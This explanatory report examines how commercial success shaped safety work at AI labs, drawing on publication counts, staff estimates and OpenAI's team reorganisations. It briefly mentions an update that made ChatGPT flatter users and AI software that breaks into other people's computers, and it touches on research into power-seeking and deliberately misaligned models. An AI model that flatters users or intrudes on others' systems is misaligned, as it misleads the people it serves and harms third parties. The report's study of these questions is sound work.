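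Neither side has published the messages in question, so outsiders can't judge who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since a company investigating a security failure has secrets to protect, including weaknesses it hasn't finished fixing. Even if OpenAI was right, the case matters for the choice between separate and embedded teams, because embedded researchers see more confidential material and so have more to lose by talking to an outside evaluator. If they can't tell which conversations are safe, many will talk to evaluators less. The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company, which would make outsiders less dependent on what employees dare to pass on.

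OpenAI kept building its own controls. On 9 November it announced Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads", on its *Safety* news page. The tool could make it much easier to carry out a decision to stop, but someone would still have to make that decision.

### Why OpenAI reorganised

Some of the changes look routine. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both closed when their leaders left, as small teams often do. The safety departures in the summer of 2026 also came during much broader turnover at the company. Within about a month, OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Fidji Simo, who had run its products. One of Axios' sources called the exits an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, though Simo stepped down for health reasons.

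Leaders' beliefs may have mattered too. Farrow and Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that OpenAI had dropped safety from the description of its purpose in its tax filings. The wording is weak evidence of what anyone believes, because a lawyer may have shortened it, but it fits with Altman's decision the month before to stop overseeing safety. However, if Altman had stopped caring about safety, he would have been unlikely to accept a costly training pause five months later, unless he had other reasons to want one.

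The planned listing could have been such a reason. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had also paused some training by early September, and that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety as they prepared to sell shares. Investors may like a simpler organisation, which would explain the word "streamlining", but they also dislike a company whose software breaks into other people's computers. The listing therefore gave OpenAI reasons both to simplify its organisation and to show attention to safety. Saving money before the listing is a poor explanation for closing Preparedness, if OpenAI did close it, because the staff apparently kept their jobs.

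The July merger has the best evidence of product pressure, because Chen named faster releases as a reason for it. A source told Axios that Greg Brockman was assembling leaders who could take OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses, so Anthropic's unexpected success with Claude Code probably contributed to the hurry. But Chen didn't mention Anthropic in his memo, and he also wrote about faster training, which OpenAI would have wanted even without customers. No comparable document connects the closure of AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment to a product. OpenAI had created Superalignment, Preparedness and Mission Alignment after ChatGPT became famous, when it had more money and more reason to show that it took the risks seriously.

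## What publication counts and staff counts show

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which counted a large number of the companies' papers, reported that their research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, while attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias, had waned. If successful products had pulled safety teams towards the problems of current users, the companies' published research should have moved in the opposite direction.

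Staff numbers could show whether the companies' private work moved in the same direction, but the labs publish very few of them.

### Sorting 9,439 papers

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Their main source was OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so they added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

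To find the safety papers, the researchers first kept every paper whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation". A language model then rejected about two-thirds of these, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A language model also sorted each paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or ethics and bias.

The publication count divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half an OpenAI paper. After this adjustment, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

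### What the companies wrote about

Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. This comparison may overstate the companies' focus on safety, because they have good commercial reasons to keep secret their work on making models more capable. Suppose a lab finishes 20 safety papers and 180 others, so that safety is 10% of its work. If it publishes 15 of the safety papers and 60 of the others, safety will make up 20% of its published papers.

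Most of the companies' safety papers were about alignment or testing, and both categories were growing quickly. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to estimate that only about 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with models in real use. By then, universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

A search of all the papers, not only the safety ones, for words connected with risky uses and harms found matches in about 4% of company papers (67) and 6% of university papers (217). The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, so it doesn't measure how much of their safety research addressed real-world harm. The table gives the adjusted number of papers on each subject and their share of all company or university papers.

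| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Behavioural effects, such as sycophancy and persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring and advertising | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
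| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Six company papers on behavioural effects in more than five years is very few, especially since the update that made ChatGPT flatter users came out the month after the data end. But universities wrote about these effects at almost the same rate, so companies were not alone in neglecting them. Companies lagged universities most on medicine and misinformation, but published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate.

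The search was also narrow. Its terms included "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasive", but none for suicide, self-harm or emotional dependence, so it could have missed some of the research most relevant to chatbot users.

### An average dominated by Google and Microsoft

Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google, wrote 969 of the company papers, and Microsoft wrote 369. Together they account for about 88% of the total. OpenAI had 64 papers and Anthropic 62, or about 8% between them. The averages therefore reflect little of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose products most exceeded their forecasts.

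The data also have gaps. Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and their measures of influence leave out the 13,000 citations of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. They credited the rest of OpenAI's work with about 17,700 citations in total.

Researchers found that the number of generative AI papers of all kinds fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind was holding back research for competitive reasons and shifting from pure research to developing Gemini. That fits scientists' accounts of its stricter publishing rules. However, secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no chatbot to protect from competitors.

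### Published work on extreme risks didn't fall

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit led by Max Tegmark, publishes a more recent count of technical safety research alone in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The count includes papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, but excludes papers on hallucinations and the reports that accompany new models.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
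|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The four companies published 22 of these papers in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. This kind of research therefore grew in 2024, when Strauss and colleagues found that generative AI papers in general were declining. Anthropic published at nearly the same pace in early 2026 as in 2025, despite Claude Code's growth and the chip shortage.

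OpenAI published the most papers in 2024, when it published twelve and closed its Superalignment team. Timing may partly explain this, because a paper can appear months after the work is finished, and some of its authors may have left by then. The fall to nine papers in 2025 is consistent with a loss of researchers, but the difference is too small to show one. In the first five months of 2026, OpenAI published papers at its 2024 rate again.

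A count like this gives a major discovery and a minor experiment equal weight. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute extended it. Differences in their judgement could easily add or remove a few papers a year.

Still, the table does not support the claim that successful products caused a lasting fall in published research on extreme risks. It can't show how much more the companies might have published without those successes. OpenAI had around 300 employees in January 2023 and thousands by 2026, so the number of safety papers it published did not grow as fast as its staff.

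### Public papers and private work

The amount of research a company publishes and the amount of work it does internally can move in opposite directions. A team that catches fraudsters or improves a self-harm filter mostly produces software and rules, and may never write a paper. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers about moderation and filtering in their database, although OpenAI had been using such filters since before ChatGPT. They also excluded system cards, where OpenAI has reported many of its safety tests.

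Companies have good reasons to keep some of this work private. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that research on resisting attacks can also teach attackers how to succeed. Interpretability research is safer to publish, so a company could have many people working on jailbreaks and few on interpretability, yet publish more about interpretability. This explanation fits Calvin French-Owen's account of OpenAI, where he saw mostly practical safety work and said most of it went unpublished.

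But secrecy may hide long-term research as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on people there who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If both kinds of work go unpublished, papers can't show which has more people working on it. The secrecy explanation is also hard to disprove, because it fits almost any pattern of papers.

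Dates and categories explain part of the conflict. OpenAI's largest known effort on mental health and teenage users came after the study's data end in March 2025. Strauss and colleagues also defined alignment to include making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless" for users, so RLHF, the training method that made ChatGPT pleasant to use, counts as pre-deployment research. Some papers on sycophancy are in the alignment category too. A researcher could therefore work full-time on improving a company's main product without writing any papers that count as deployment research in the study.

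This explanation is probably better than secrecy alone, because it relies on the study's own definitions rather than on guesses about private work.

### Commercial incentives or fear of extinction?

Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern they found. One is commercial, since a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may lose customers or help people sue it. The other is a belief that advanced AI could threaten human survival. They argue that people who hold this belief see the model itself as the source of danger, and so prefer studying it in the laboratory to studying what its users do.

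A commercial wish to avoid embarrassing subjects could explain why the companies published few papers on misinformation. It doesn't explain why they published relatively many on accuracy, since hallucinations embarrass developers and have already led to lawsuits. But customers want accurate answers, so research on hallucinations also helps sell the product. The companies may have chosen subjects more for their usefulness than to avoid embarrassment.

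Delaney and colleagues provide some support for this. They sorted 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback, including RLHF | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness (working reliably in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
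| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 |
| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

They then asked how each subject might help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation or the usefulness of its models. Human feedback, the largest subject, also had the clearest benefit for products. They expected companies to favour ready-to-use methods such as RLHF over more speculative ones, because the rewards would be quicker and more certain. Research on power-seeking offers a company much less, since it might limit what a model can do for customers.

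The main exception is interpretability, which was the second-largest subject even though its commercial benefits were indirect and uncertain. Anthropic wrote most of the papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought the company's values and history might explain this better than its incentives. So beliefs probably did affect the choice of research, at least at Anthropic.

However, beliefs alone can't easily explain a change after 2022. Delaney and colleagues note that concern about large-scale AI risks was an important reason for founding all three companies, long before ChatGPT. That concern may have influenced how the companies spent their new money, but something else must have changed. The study also can't show whether research moved away from deployment, because it deliberately excluded work on systems already in use.

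Labs have since shifted towards some of the neglected subjects. By 2026 OpenAI listed "safety oversight & control" among its research areas, and Anthropic was paying outside fellows to study models deliberately made misaligned, according to the Future of Life Institute. Delaney and colleagues had not expected companies to gain much more incentive to work on misaligned models.

### Kokotajlo's count of the people who left

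Kokotajlo gave the best-known count of safety staff in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He said of the departures, "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

Goldman named ten people who had left besides Kokotajlo, including Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder John Schulman, and Collin Burns, who worked on the weak-to-strong experiment. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record, but Goldman's article includes no staff figure from the company. The count is therefore credible as a rough number of departures.

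Kokotajlo's count of departures is less reliable as a measure of how much long-term safety work remained. He had left OpenAI four months earlier, and he didn't say how many people it had hired since. He also said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. A group can lose nearly half its members and recover by hiring, though new people may take years to gain the same knowledge and influence.

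Kokotajlo suspected that the others who left also thought OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready to handle it, though he couldn't speak for all of them. He had started to consider leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, which "sort of sealed the deal". He linked the departures only partly to products, and his count doesn't show that ChatGPT's success caused them.

### How a team can grow and shrink at the same time

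Jacob Hilton estimated that OpenAI had 30 people working on alignment in August 2022, when the company had around 300 employees. If the group of about 30 that Kokotajlo counted was roughly the same size in November 2023, when OpenAI had about 700 employees, its share of staff had already fallen from 10% to about 4% through company growth alone. However, Hilton and Kokotajlo may not have been counting the same kind of staff.

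More recent totals are larger. At the 2026 Musk trial, Zico Kolter said OpenAI had about 200 safety staff. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) puts the company's total staff at about 4,500 that March, which would make safety staff about 4.4% of employees. It also reports that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year, when it would need about 355 safety staff to keep the same share.

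Kolter's 200 covers many kinds of safety work, so comparing it with Kokotajlo's 16 does not show that long-term research grew twelvefold. The following example uses company totals close to OpenAI's and the same 200 safety staff, but the division between the two kinds of work is invented.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 300 | 4,500 |
| Long-term safety staff | 30 | 50 |
| Deployment safety staff | 10 | 150 |
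| All safety staff as a share of the company | 13% | 4.4% |
| Long-term staff as a share of the company | 10% | 1.1% |
| Long-term staff as a share of safety staff | 75% | 25% |

This company could truthfully say that it had five times as many safety staff as before and that its long-term research team had grown by two-thirds. But a critic could point out that safety's share of the company's staff had fallen by two-thirds, and that most safety staff now worked on current products.

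The fall in share may also exaggerate the loss of priority. Salespeople and customer support staff make a company bigger without taking chips from safety researchers, so it is fairer to compare alignment staff with research staff alone. By Hilton's figures, about one in five OpenAI researchers worked on alignment in 2022. Late in 2025, Mark Chen said the research staff numbered about 500. OpenAI would have needed about 100 alignment researchers to keep the same proportion, but the known figures don't show whether it had that many.

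### Counts across several labs

In the March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a "rough estimate" of safety staffing and said the investment in it looked like "a rounding error" beside spending on more powerful systems. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff (about 3.4%) among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

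In the same summary, about 200 of the safety staff are at OpenAI and two or three are at xAI, which would leave about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. If these numbers are right, OpenAI, the company with the most popular product, had a larger share of its employees in safety than the four companies had on average.

But the result is weak because, as Mentat points out, the count doesn't define a safety role, and OpenAI may use the term more broadly than the others. The totals also go out of date quickly. Late in 2026, for instance, Anthropic moved 100 or more technical employees to safety-related work, a large number compared with the 170 people at two companies that March.

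Staff counts also usually leave out research that a company pays outsiders to do. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research in February 2026, and Google DeepMind's safety fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, the Future of Life Institute reports. Staff counts become less informative as AI agents do more of the research, because a small team with many chips may run more experiments than a large team with few.

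### What labs would have to disclose

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for roughly the staff figures that would help most: the number of full-time technical staff in each safety team, counting each person once, and whether the team worked on immediate product safety or longer-term research. OpenAI listed its research areas, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of them gave a number. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave one. It reported more than ten people, all in a team for immediate product safety.

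To settle how successful products affected safety work, labs would need to publish at least the following, with figures for every year since 2022:

- **Staff:** the number of people in deployment safety and long-term safety research, using the same definitions each year, together with the size of the research division and the whole company.
- **Movement:** how many safety staff the company hired, lost or transferred, and how many temporarily left their usual work to deal with a product emergency.
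- **Compute:** how much each kind of safety work requested and received, including any that managers took back to serve customers.
- **Unpublished research:** the number of safety projects completed, delayed or withheld, with the reason for each decision. A company could leave out details that would help attackers.
- **Decisions:** dated records of why managers moved people or chips, which an independent auditor could read if the company won't publish them.

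The staff figures would show whether deployment work had taken staff from long-term research or grown alongside it, but only the records of decisions could show whether a product was the reason.

Recent experience gives little reason to expect labs to disclose all this voluntarily. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that developers became less open about their models in 2025 after improving the year before. Some of the requested information is commercially sensitive, particularly how labs divide their chips, but a competitor would probably gain little from knowing that a lab has 40 people working on self-harm and 60 on alignment.

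Even complete figures would measure effort, not results. A company might reduce harms from its chatbots with a small team and good tools, or fail to reduce them with a large team. Strauss and colleagues suggest giving verified academics limited samples of data from deployed systems, and giving accredited auditors more under confidentiality agreements. Researchers could then study whether chatbots draw people into addictive habits or extreme content.
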